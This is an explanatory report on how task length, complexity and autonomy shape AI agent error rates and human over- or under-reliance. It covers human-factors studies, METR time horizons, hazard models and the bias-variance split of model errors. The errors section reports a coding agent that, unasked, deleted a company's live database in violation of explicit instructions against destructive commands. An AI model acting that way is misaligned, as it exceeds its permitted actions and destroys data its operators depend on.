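# How task complexity and autonomy change error rates and user reliance on automated systems

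## What task complexity, autonomy, error and reliance mean

Automation is technology that takes over work a person would otherwise do. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define it broadly, as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". This definition covers aircraft autopilots, factory temperature controllers and AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools, for instance to run code or send messages. For some fifty years, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have asked how such systems fail and how their users respond. In one accident that Lee and See describe, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The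 complexity of a task and how much of it the system does by itself affect both how likely the system is to fail and how likely its users are to step in when it does.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to update its customer database. Several months of changes, such as new addresses, merged firms and closed accounts, are recorded in emails, forms and spreadsheets. The agent has to find the changes, match each one to a record, resolve conflicts, write the new values and delete the records of customers who have left. This takes 100 steps, where a step is a single action such as running a query or overwriting a field. One employee supervises the agent alongside her other work. She can read its log and stop it at any point.

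### The complexity of the task and of the system

Correcting one phone number is simpler than reconciling two customer lists, but tasks can differ in complexity in several ways. In *Task complexity* (1986), Wood divides every task into products (what the task has to yield), acts (what someone must do to get there) and information cues (the facts they must attend to). Wood uses these to define three dimensions of complexity. Component complexity grows with the number of acts and cues. Coordinative complexity grows with the dependencies between acts, such as an agent having to match two records before it can merge them. Dynamic complexity grows when the relation between cues and products changes during the work. If salespeople keep editing the database while the agent runs, an address that was right at step 10 may be wrong by step 60.

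*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of software that supports decisions in industrial tasks, counts the first two dimensions. Component complexity is the number of distinct cues, summed over the acts. Coordinative complexity is the number of links in which one act depends on another, and each link counts twice as much as a cue, as Wood had suggested. The researchers fixed the time window of their scenarios, so dynamic complexity played almost no part. A task of 100 acts with one cue each and no links scores 100. If every act after the first needs the result of the one before, the 99 links add 198, for a total of 298. The double weight is a convention, and the scores do not imply that the linked task will go wrong three times as often, but they do show why the number of steps alone is a poor measure of complexity.

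Researchers who study AI agents use similar lists. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) rates a goal's complexity by the length of the plan relative to the steps a human would need, how far the task breaks down into levels of subtasks, and how many objectives the agent must satisfy at once. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) scores tasks by how strictly one step must follow another and how much conditions change along the way, much as Wood does. But its score also includes the loss of performance observed when several agents shared the task, so it cannot be used to explain performance.

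Beckmann and Goode (2017), in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, reserve "complexity" for properties of the task and the situation, and "difficulty" for what a particular performer experiences in dealing with them. Someone who has done a similar job before may find a complex task easy. Novelty is hard to place in either category because it depends on both the situation and who is facing it. For example, a record format that is new to the agent may be routine for the supervisor. Novelty still belongs in any working definition of task complexity, as long as the definition specifies for whom the task is new.

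The complexity of a task also differs from the complexity of a system. Beckmann and Goode worked with simulated systems in which a person changes some inputs and watches the outputs respond. The same simulation can be used for two tasks, finding out how the inputs affect the outputs and steering the outputs to target values. These tasks differ in complexity because they require different mental steps. When Beckmann and Goode compared the performance of 294 students on four such systems, neither the number of variables nor the number of relationships was a good indicator of how complex the steering task was. The largest number of dependencies affecting any single output seemed more promising. In their account, the task's complexity depended on how much a person had to process at the same time.

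The same distinction applies to the system that does the work. System complexity depends on how many parts the system has and how they interact. The database agent consists of a language model, the software that passes on the model's commands, passwords and permissions, the database and its backups. Correcting one phone number is a trivial task, but it involves all of these parts, and a wrongly set permission can make it fail. A short script, by contrast, can carry out thousands of chained calculations with very few parts that could fail.

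### Autonomy

Autonomy is how much a system decides and does without a person's instruction or approval. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own scale from manual to automatic. An agent that only collects customers' changes from the emails automates the first stage. Flagging pairs of records that look like duplicates belongs to the second stage, picking which record to keep belongs to the third, and deleting the other one belongs to the fourth.

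Each stage can be automated to different levels. For the choice of action, Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-level scale based on Sheridan's work in the 1970s. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At the next three, it lists the options, narrows them to a few, then suggests one. At the fifth level it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at the sixth it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at the seventh it acts first and informs the human afterwards. At the tenth it decides everything and ignores the human. A company can set the level for each stage separately, letting its agent gather and analyse freely but requiring the supervisor's approval before any deletion. Researchers often want a single ranking, so they say a system has a higher degree of automation when it takes over later stages or does more within a stage. A higher degree tends to help while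 the system works but hurt when it fails.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* names its five levels after the user's role. As an operator, the supervisor runs the update herself and calls on the agent for help. As a collaborator, she divides the records with the agent and can take over its share at any time. As a consultant, she gives preferences and feedback while the agent plans and does the work. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. As an observer, she can only read the log and press an emergency off-switch.

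The five roles rest on the claim that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and can do so independently of its capability, meaning how well it performs. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which in practice depends on what the agent's tools let it do. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one that can access the whole web but keeps asking for feedback has low autonomy and high agency.

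Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define autonomy differently, as an agent's performance frontier across tasks of increasing complexity. An agent that succeeds at harder tasks is therefore more autonomous. This definition is useful for deciding how much to delegate. But it can't be used to study what happens when a company stops requiring approvals for the same agent, because the agent's autonomy, defined this way, hasn't changed. The design-choice definition is better for questions about errors and supervision, though it is hard to apply consistently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* itself proposes a test that gives an agent more and more help until it passes some threshold of success, then assigns the level according to how much help the agent needed, which is largely a measure of capability.

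### Errors

It is easy to confuse how often errors occur with how much harm they do. Suppose one agent gets two of the 100 steps wrong in every run, and each mistake costs $5 to fix. Its errors cost $10 a run. A second agent makes an error in only one run out of 1,000, but that error deletes a database table and costs $50,000, an average of $50 a run. The second agent has a far lower error rate, but its errors cost five times as much per run. In general, the expected loss is the probability of each kind of error multiplied by its cost, summed over all kinds, and much of the cost depends on whether anyone can undo the step.

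Something similar to the second agent's bad run happened at PocketOS, a software company, in the spring of 2026. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where changes are tested away from the live service, when it found a mismatch in its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem unasked and deleted the company's entire live database, despite instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly requested them. The deletion took about nine seconds, according to the founder in Good Morning America's *AI agent error causes mayhem at tech company* (2026). A supervisor reading a log could not have intervened in that time. The task was simple, but the error was severe because the agent could reach the live database.

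Errors also differ in form. An error of omission is a failure to do something the task required, and an error of commission is doing something wrong. The agent makes an error of omission if it overlooks a customer's change of address and an error of commission if it overwrites a correct address. Research on automation bias, the habit of letting an automated aid replace one's own examination, applies the same terms more narrowly to people who use automation. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a user's omission error as missing a problem because the aid failed to detect it. A user makes a commission error by following the aid's directive without checking it against other information, or even when other information contradicts it.

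Skitka's team produced both in the laboratory. Eighty students flew simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events shown on gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told this half that the instruments were always right but the aid could be wrong. The aid failed to announce six events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. For six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Students followed these wrong recommendations an average of 3.92 times out of six, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

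The aided students still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without the aid. The aid prevented more errors than it caused, and the errors it caused came when it failed and only the student could notice. The students were undergraduates with no relevant expertise, so the exact rates are a poor guide to error rates in a cockpit or an office, but the pattern explains why the overall error rate can fall while one kind of error becomes more common.

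### Trust and reliance

Reliance means acting on a system's output or leaving the system to work unchecked, while trust is what the user believes or feels about it. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve one's goals in a situation marked by uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a controller but not use it because switching it on takes longer than doing the job by hand. A supervisor with forty other tasks may approve an agent's deletions despite real doubts about them.

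Skitka's experiment shows that trust and reliance can diverge. The students estimated that the aid had alerted them correctly about 81 per cent of the time and that about 82 per cent of its recommendations were correct. The true figure was 94 per cent in both cases. They gave these estimates after the last flight, so they may have rated the aid more highly earlier on. Although they underestimated its accuracy, they still followed it in most of its mistakes. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of whether people are checking the aid.

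People can rely on automation too much or too little. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named these failures misuse and disuse, terms the field still uses. Misuse leads people to monitor automation badly or make biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See's example of misuse is an Airbus A320 crew that trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

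False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the problem being detected is. Suppose one customer record in 1,000 is a duplicate, and a detector catches every duplicate but also flags 1 per cent of the good records. It will raise about ten false alarms for each true one, so it is understandable if a supervisor learns to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard for how people will then perform, leaving the operator whatever work remains.

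Misuse and disuse make sense only relative to a right amount of reliance. Whether a supervisor who checks five of the agent's 100 steps is over-relying on it depends on how often the agent errs, how much harm an error would do and how much effort checking takes her. One missed error doesn't prove misuse, since even a sensible amount of checking will miss some errors.

The company with the database therefore faces three connected questions. The first is how the length and complexity of the update, and of the system that performs it, affect how often the agent makes errors and what kind it makes. The second is how those errors and the agent's autonomy affect how closely the supervisor reads the log, how readily she gives approval, and whether she could still do the job herself. The third is which of the agent's errors end up in the customer records, given what the supervisor does.

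## How the chance of failure grows with the length of a task

### Success over many steps

Suppose an agent must complete 100 steps to update a customer database. Assume it gets each step right with probability p, an error on one step does not affect its chances on the others, and nothing corrects errors afterwards. Its chance of getting all n steps of a task right is then p^n. If step accuracy is 99 per cent, the agent gets all 100 steps right about 37 per cent of the time. Raising step accuracy to 99.9 per cent increases this to about 90 per cent.

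The longest task an agent can finish with a chosen probability of success, s, is n = ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the step accuracy and ln is the natural logarithm. For a 50 per cent chance of success, this gives 69 steps at a step accuracy of 99 per cent and 693 steps at 99.9 per cent. If the company wants a 99 per cent chance of a flawless run, the limits fall to one step and ten steps respectively. An agent would need a step accuracy of 99.99 per cent to complete all 100 steps with that chance of success.

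Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent barely changes its score on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a study of how language models carry out long tasks, and argue that short tests can make progress seem to flatten while the length of the tasks that models can complete is still growing fast.

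Requiring a run to have no errors is a strict standard. An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right makes an average of one error per 100-step run. About 37 per cent of these runs have no errors, another 37 per cent have exactly one, and 26 per cent have more. If the steps are unrelated corrections to phone numbers, a run with one error still leaves 99 good records. But if each step uses the result of the one before, a bad match at step 5 can make every later step wrong. The formula matters most for tasks of this second kind, which score high on Wood's coordinative complexity.

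The predicted success rate also depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. An agent might misread a company's date format in one run out of ten, get 10 per cent of the steps in that run wrong, and make no other errors. Its average step accuracy would be 99 per cent, the same as before, but 90 per cent of its runs would be flawless. Average step accuracy alone therefore can't predict how often a long task succeeds, because that also depends on whether errors are spread evenly or concentrated in particular runs or tasks.

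### What repair changes

Most agents can notice some of their mistakes, for instance when a program returns an error message or a total doesn't add up. If an agent fixes a share c of its errors before they do any damage, the rate of uncorrected errors per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). An agent that makes an error on 1 per cent of steps but fixes nine in ten of those errors has an effective step accuracy of 99.9 per cent instead of 99 per cent. This raises its chance of getting through 100 steps from 37 to 90 per cent, even though it makes mistakes as often as before.

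This calculation overstates the benefit of checking, because a check can also make a correct step wrong. If the same check spoils one correct step in every 200, the error rate is about 0.6 per cent per step and the chance of a flawless run is 55 per cent. The benefit also depends on when the agent finds the error. Discovering a wrong match before merging two records loses only a little time, but an agent that has already deleted the original may be unable to undo the mistake.

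### Measuring length in human time

Few real tasks consist of equal, countable steps. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. One of METR's tasks, described in the newsletter Understanding AI, is to speed up trading software by writing custom code for graphics processors without changing what the software does. Human programmers need about eight hours for it.

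METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions as the agent. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The agent then gets six runs at each task, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The curve has the form

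success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is the point at which the same curve crosses 80 per cent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in early 2025, the 50 per cent horizon was 59 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon only 15.

METR (2026) explains that the horizon measures how much human labour an agent can replace with a 50% chance of success, and that agents usually finish much faster than people do. People often misread the horizon as the time an agent can work unattended. The human completion times come from people new to the project. An employee who knows the code could finish sooner, so a two-hour horizon covers less than two hours of her ordinary work.

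METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. By the same rule, correcting a hundred unrelated phone numbers in a database would count as one very short task done 100 times, however likely it is that all the corrections are right. Reconciling two customer lists would count as a single long task, because each decision depends on earlier ones.

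Length explains only part of an agent's success. GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the task length at which it was expected to succeed half the time. METR looked at its results on tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It solved about a third of these tasks in every run, another third in none, and the rest in some runs but not others. If it had an even chance on every task of that length, it would have succeeded in all six runs on only about one task in 64. So a user who knows that a job takes two hours still doesn't know which group it falls into.

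### The latest horizons and how far to trust them

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision with 228 tasks, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. In the revised estimates, the longest horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with about every seven months since 2019. By March, the newest model was close to the limit of what the tasks could measure. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

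The estimates become so vague because few of the tasks are long. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed human attempts at just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. When a model solves most of the tasks, the point where its curve crosses 50 per cent depends on a handful of long ones, so small choices in the analysis matter more. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on older ones.

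METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A week-long horizon on tasks that a program can score is therefore weak evidence of how well models would do a week of work that a person has to assess.

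The trend is more robust than any individual horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, varied the treatment of the human times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent. However, including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

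The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used a flexible curve to estimate how hard METR's tasks are for these models. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but it rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

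### The half-life model

An agent that can do an eight-hour task often can't do a sixteen-hour one, even if the longer task is like two eight-hour tasks in a row. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explains this with a model that applies p^n to minutes of human work instead of steps. The model assumes a constant hazard rate, which means that an agent that hasn't yet failed is as likely to fail in the next minute's worth of human work late in the task as it is early on. The probability of success then falls exponentially with task length, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample over time, and the 50 per cent horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour task has a 25 per cent chance of completing a sixteen-hour one.

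Under the model, the 50 per cent horizon, or half-life, determines the horizon for every other success rate. The horizon for success probability s is ln(s)/ln(0.5) times the half-life. This is about a third of the half-life for 80 per cent success, a seventh for 90 per cent, a seventieth for 99 per cent and 1/700 for 99.9 per cent. Each additional nine in the success rate divides the horizon by about ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 per cent horizon was about a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon. The model predicts 0.32, and Ord considers the difference within the margin of error.

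From the ratios, Ord also calculates that if horizons double every seven months, the 99 per cent horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50 per cent horizon does. The delay falls to a little over two years if horizons double every 131 days.

Ord fitted his exponential curves to METR's data by eye and judged them about as good overall as METR's own curves, which have two free parameters instead of one. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks which must all succeed, and that the agents of early 2025 were poor at recovering from mistakes. But he did not formally compare the curves, and he left open whether the pattern would hold outside METR's tasks.

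The people METR timed did not fit the constant-hazard model. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a success rate of about 6 per cent at 12 hours. Their actual rate was above 20 per cent. People may be better at correcting their own mistakes, or the figures may mix strong and weak performers, with the strong ones accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

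### Does the hazard fall during a task?

In 2026, Ord changed his view, writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their hazard rates fall as a task goes on. The evidence came from fits of a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter to the exponential. The hazard is constant when the shape is 1 and falls over time when the shape is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes Ord's revision and also cites fits by Hamilton (2026), with shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

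If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, success drops more slowly beyond the 50 per cent horizon than the half-life model predicts. But more of the failures then come early, so the success rate on shorter tasks is lower than the model predicts. The table applies three curves to an imaginary agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours and shows the longest task it could do at higher levels of reliability.

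| Required success | Constant hazard | METR's curve with β = 1 | Weibull curve with shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 4 hours 25 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 24 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 3 seconds |

The horizons predicted by the curves differ by a factor of two at an 80 per cent success rate and by a factor of about seventeen at 99 per cent. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. The choice of curve therefore matters a great deal to a company that needs its agent to be right 99 times in 100, but there is little data to guide that choice.

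Figures from everyday work also show success falling more slowly than a half-life would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for research tasks that its staff delegated to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23 and 13 per cent. These rates are for whole tasks, not single steps, but they allow a rough test. The longer tasks take about twice as long, so if the chance of failure per hour were constant, their success rate would be the square of the rate for the shorter tasks, or 21 per cent in October and 5 per cent in March. The actual rates were considerably higher in both months.

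Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's internal results with an extrapolation from METR's data, which gives an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's real work, which is therefore about 12 minutes. If the chance of failure per minute (the hazard) were constant, an agent with a 12-minute horizon would complete under 4 per cent of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI reports 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours.

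A likely explanation is that delegated tasks vary greatly in difficulty for reasons unrelated to length. Some short requests are vague or impossible, while some long ones are routine for an agent. Researchers may also delegate a long task only when they expect it to go well. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from better choices of task. The amount of human help also affects success. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cites separate OpenAI figures showing that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

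### Why one curve cannot settle it

Differences in difficulty between tasks complicate the debate, because they can make the chance of failure appear to fall over time even when no agent becomes more reliable as it works. Suppose that every task has a constant hazard, but that half of the tasks at each length are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour. About 72 per cent of one-hour tasks succeed, which looks like a 28 per cent chance of failing in the first hour. By the sixth hour, the apparent chance of failing in that hour has dropped to under 9 per cent, because the hard tasks account for most of the early failures and the successes at greater lengths come almost entirely from easy tasks.

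Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves which kinds of hazard within tasks could produce METR's curve, depending on the value of β. When β is below 1, the hazard could be falling, constant or rising. When β is exactly 1, it could be constant or rising, and when β is above 1, it can only be rising. A Weibull fit with a shape below 1 is also compatible with a rising hazard within every task. More data of the same type would not resolve the ambiguity, because METR's curve is based on whether agents completed tasks of different lengths, while the hazard within a task depends on what happens during the task.

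Running the same task several times shows how much tasks differ. In the example above, the agent completes a two-hour task 56 per cent of the time. The chance that it succeeds in both of two runs is 41 per cent, the same as its chance of completing a four-hour task once. These chances are equal because two runs double the agent's exposure to risk, as does doubling the length of the task if the hazard is constant. If the hazard rises during a task, a task less than twice as long carries the same risk as two runs, and if the hazard falls, the task must be more than twice as long.

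Zhao applied this reasoning to METR's published runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. For several leading models, the results suggested a rising one. The cleanest comparison used runs from different batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault. It showed a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older data and for three out of five in the newer data. When the analysis of the newer data included only tasks that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The result therefore depends on how METR obtained the human times.

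Even with repeated runs, researchers must also assume that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard for the agent as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. If it is false, long tasks may fail more often because they are harder from the start, and the failures do not show whether risk builds up along the way. METR's data normally cannot test this assumption, because each task has only one length and the records show only the final outcome.

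### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the prefix assumption with a task that a program could check at every step. The model received a starting number and two lists. At each step, it multiplied the current number by an entry from one list and added an entry from the other. The 24-step version was identical to the first 24 steps of the 48-step version, so any difference in performance on those steps had to come from what surrounded them. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model with its reasoning mode switched on, tried 100 problems eight times at each length.

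The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. This implies that accuracy per step fell from about 99.4 to 98.6 per cent, so the error rate per step more than doubled. Three more experiments with new problems also found lower success on the same steps when the task was longer. The gap was larger in the one that used a second model, gpt-oss-20b, where success on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

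Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt. In an experiment that separated the causes, doubling the lists lowered success on the first 24 steps by 11.5 points even when the model had to return only 24 values. Asking for all 48 values made little difference beyond that. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the loss, and asking for more values also clearly lowered success. The extra list entries added only 144 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) to Qwen3-8B's prompt, a tiny amount compared with the prompts researchers usually use to study the effects of long input.

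These numbers are not a reliable guide to agents at work, because the models were small, the task was arithmetic, and neither model used tools or could test its answers. But the experiments do show that a model's step accuracy can change with the length of the task, so one can't just measure it on short tasks and raise it to the power of n. If the customer agent gets 99 per cent of steps right in a 20-step trial, it may do worse on the same kind of step in a 100-step update, and p^n would then overestimate the chance of finishing without an error.

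### Errors that lead to further errors

The compounding formula also leaves out the effect of an error on later steps. An agent builds on a record of its earlier work, and mistakes in that record may make the next step more likely to go wrong. For example, an agent with 99 per cent step accuracy might have an error rate of 5 per cent per step after its first mistake. It would still complete 37 per cent of 100-step tasks without error, because the higher rate applies only to runs that already contain a mistake. But the average number of errors per run would rise from 1 to about 2.5. Someone would then have more errors to find and undo, and the agent would be less likely to repair its own work.

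Sinha and colleagues tested language models for this effect using a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers. In each turn they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running sum. Even models that were almost perfect on the first turn became less accurate as the turns went on, though larger models stayed accurate for more turns.

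Accuracy might have declined because the longer conversation was harder to process, or because the model's earlier mistakes in it led to new ones. To separate these causes, the researchers wrote artificial histories with a controlled share of wrong answers and measured accuracy on a later turn. When a history contained no errors, any decline had to come from length. Adding errors to a history of the same length lowered accuracy further, and more errors lowered it more. Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew, but size alone did not protect them from the effect of the errors.

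This may happen because a language model continues the text in front of it, and a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were largely unaffected. In the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, accuracy on the later turn stayed about the same however many errors the planted history contained. Reasoning also let models carry out far more additions in a single turn. Since most agents now run on reasoning models, errors of this type are probably a smaller problem than they were. An agent can still act on its earlier mistakes in other ways, for example by relying on a record that it merged incorrectly an hour before.

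Zhao measured an effect of task length even though both models reasoned before they answered. The comparison counted only runs whose first steps were all correct, so mistakes in earlier answers cannot explain the loss of accuracy. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its failure rate returned to about the level of a short task. This suggests splitting the customer database update into stages and starting each one in a new session. The company would need to verify the list of matched records before the agent begins to merge and delete them, because the agent would treat any undetected wrong match as correct in the next stage.

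## How the kinds of error change on harder tasks

Two AI agents that update customer records may both get one record in ten wrong and still need very different supervision. One swaps the day and month in every American date, so that 4 March becomes 3 April. Once its supervisor learns this, she can check the American customers herself or add a line to the agent's instructions. The other agent gets a different tenth of the records wrong on each run, with no pattern she can find, so she can't write an instruction to prevent the errors or safely skip any group of records. If she runs this agent twice and compares the results, though, about nine in ten of its errors will show up as disagreements, whereas the agent that misreads dates will make the same mistakes both times.

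### Bias and variance

Statisticians describe this difference by splitting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a system's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. The split usually describes how a model's predictions would change if someone trained it again. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) instead apply it to a single trained model that attempts the same task many times.

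Suppose an agent must decide which of four records, A to D, belongs to a customer, and the right answer is A. Each answer can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen record and a 0 for the others, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). A run's error is the sum of the squared differences from the right answer, which is 0 if the agent chooses A and 2 otherwise. The average error over several runs is bias squared plus variance, where bias squared is the squared distance between the average answer and the right answer. If ten runs all choose B, the average answer is (0, 1, 0, 0), and the whole error of 2 is bias squared. If four runs choose A, three B, two C and one D, six of the ten are wrong, so the average error is 1.2. The average answer is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so bias squared is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.5, and the remaining 0.7 is variance. The table adds a case in which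 nine runs choose A and one chooses B.

| Answers in ten runs (A is right) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 A, 3 B, 2 C, 1 D | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 58% |
| 9 A, 1 B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column error-incoherence. It describes the make-up of the errors, not their number, so the agent in the bottom row can be by far the most accurate and still have the highest error-incoherence. The calculation above uses the Brier score, one of three error measures in the paper. The main results use a measure based on logarithms of probabilities, but the overall pattern was similar with all three.

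### Longer reasoning, harder questions and larger models

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models, all released in 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), and tried to fix bugs in real software projects (SWE-bench). They also answered questions about their own behaviour, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts per question. For the multiple-choice tests, they collected three answers with each of ten sets of worked examples, so the variance includes the effect of changing the prompt. For the software tasks, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed and measured how much these results varied between attempts.

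The researchers then sorted the questions by the average length of a model's reasoning. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, in the software tasks, with the number of actions. Models were also less accurate on questions they reasoned about for longer, so sorting by length roughly ranks the questions by difficulty. On harder questions, the models were less likely to repeat the same wrong answer and more likely to give different ones.

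To separate length from difficulty, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one. By contrast, giving the models a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning therefore doesn't seem to make answers inconsistent by itself. An attempt that runs unusually long for its question may instead be a sign that the model is unsure or has made a mistake in its reasoning.

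Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. When the researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. In the example of the four records, a vote among the scattered runs would pick A, the right record, but a vote among the ten runs that chose B would still pick the wrong one. A company can rarely use this method for an agent that works on a live database, because each attempt changes the data the next one would start from.

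Larger models did not reliably make more consistent errors. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, a trend Hägele and colleagues describe as noisy. Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty, but on hard questions their bias shrank faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

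The researchers found the same thing in a simpler setting, where they trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, they got better at heading for the right point sooner than they became consistent in reaching it.

### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

The paper concludes from these results that if capable AI systems mostly fail erratically, their failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics objected to the term, this conclusion and the design of the experiments.

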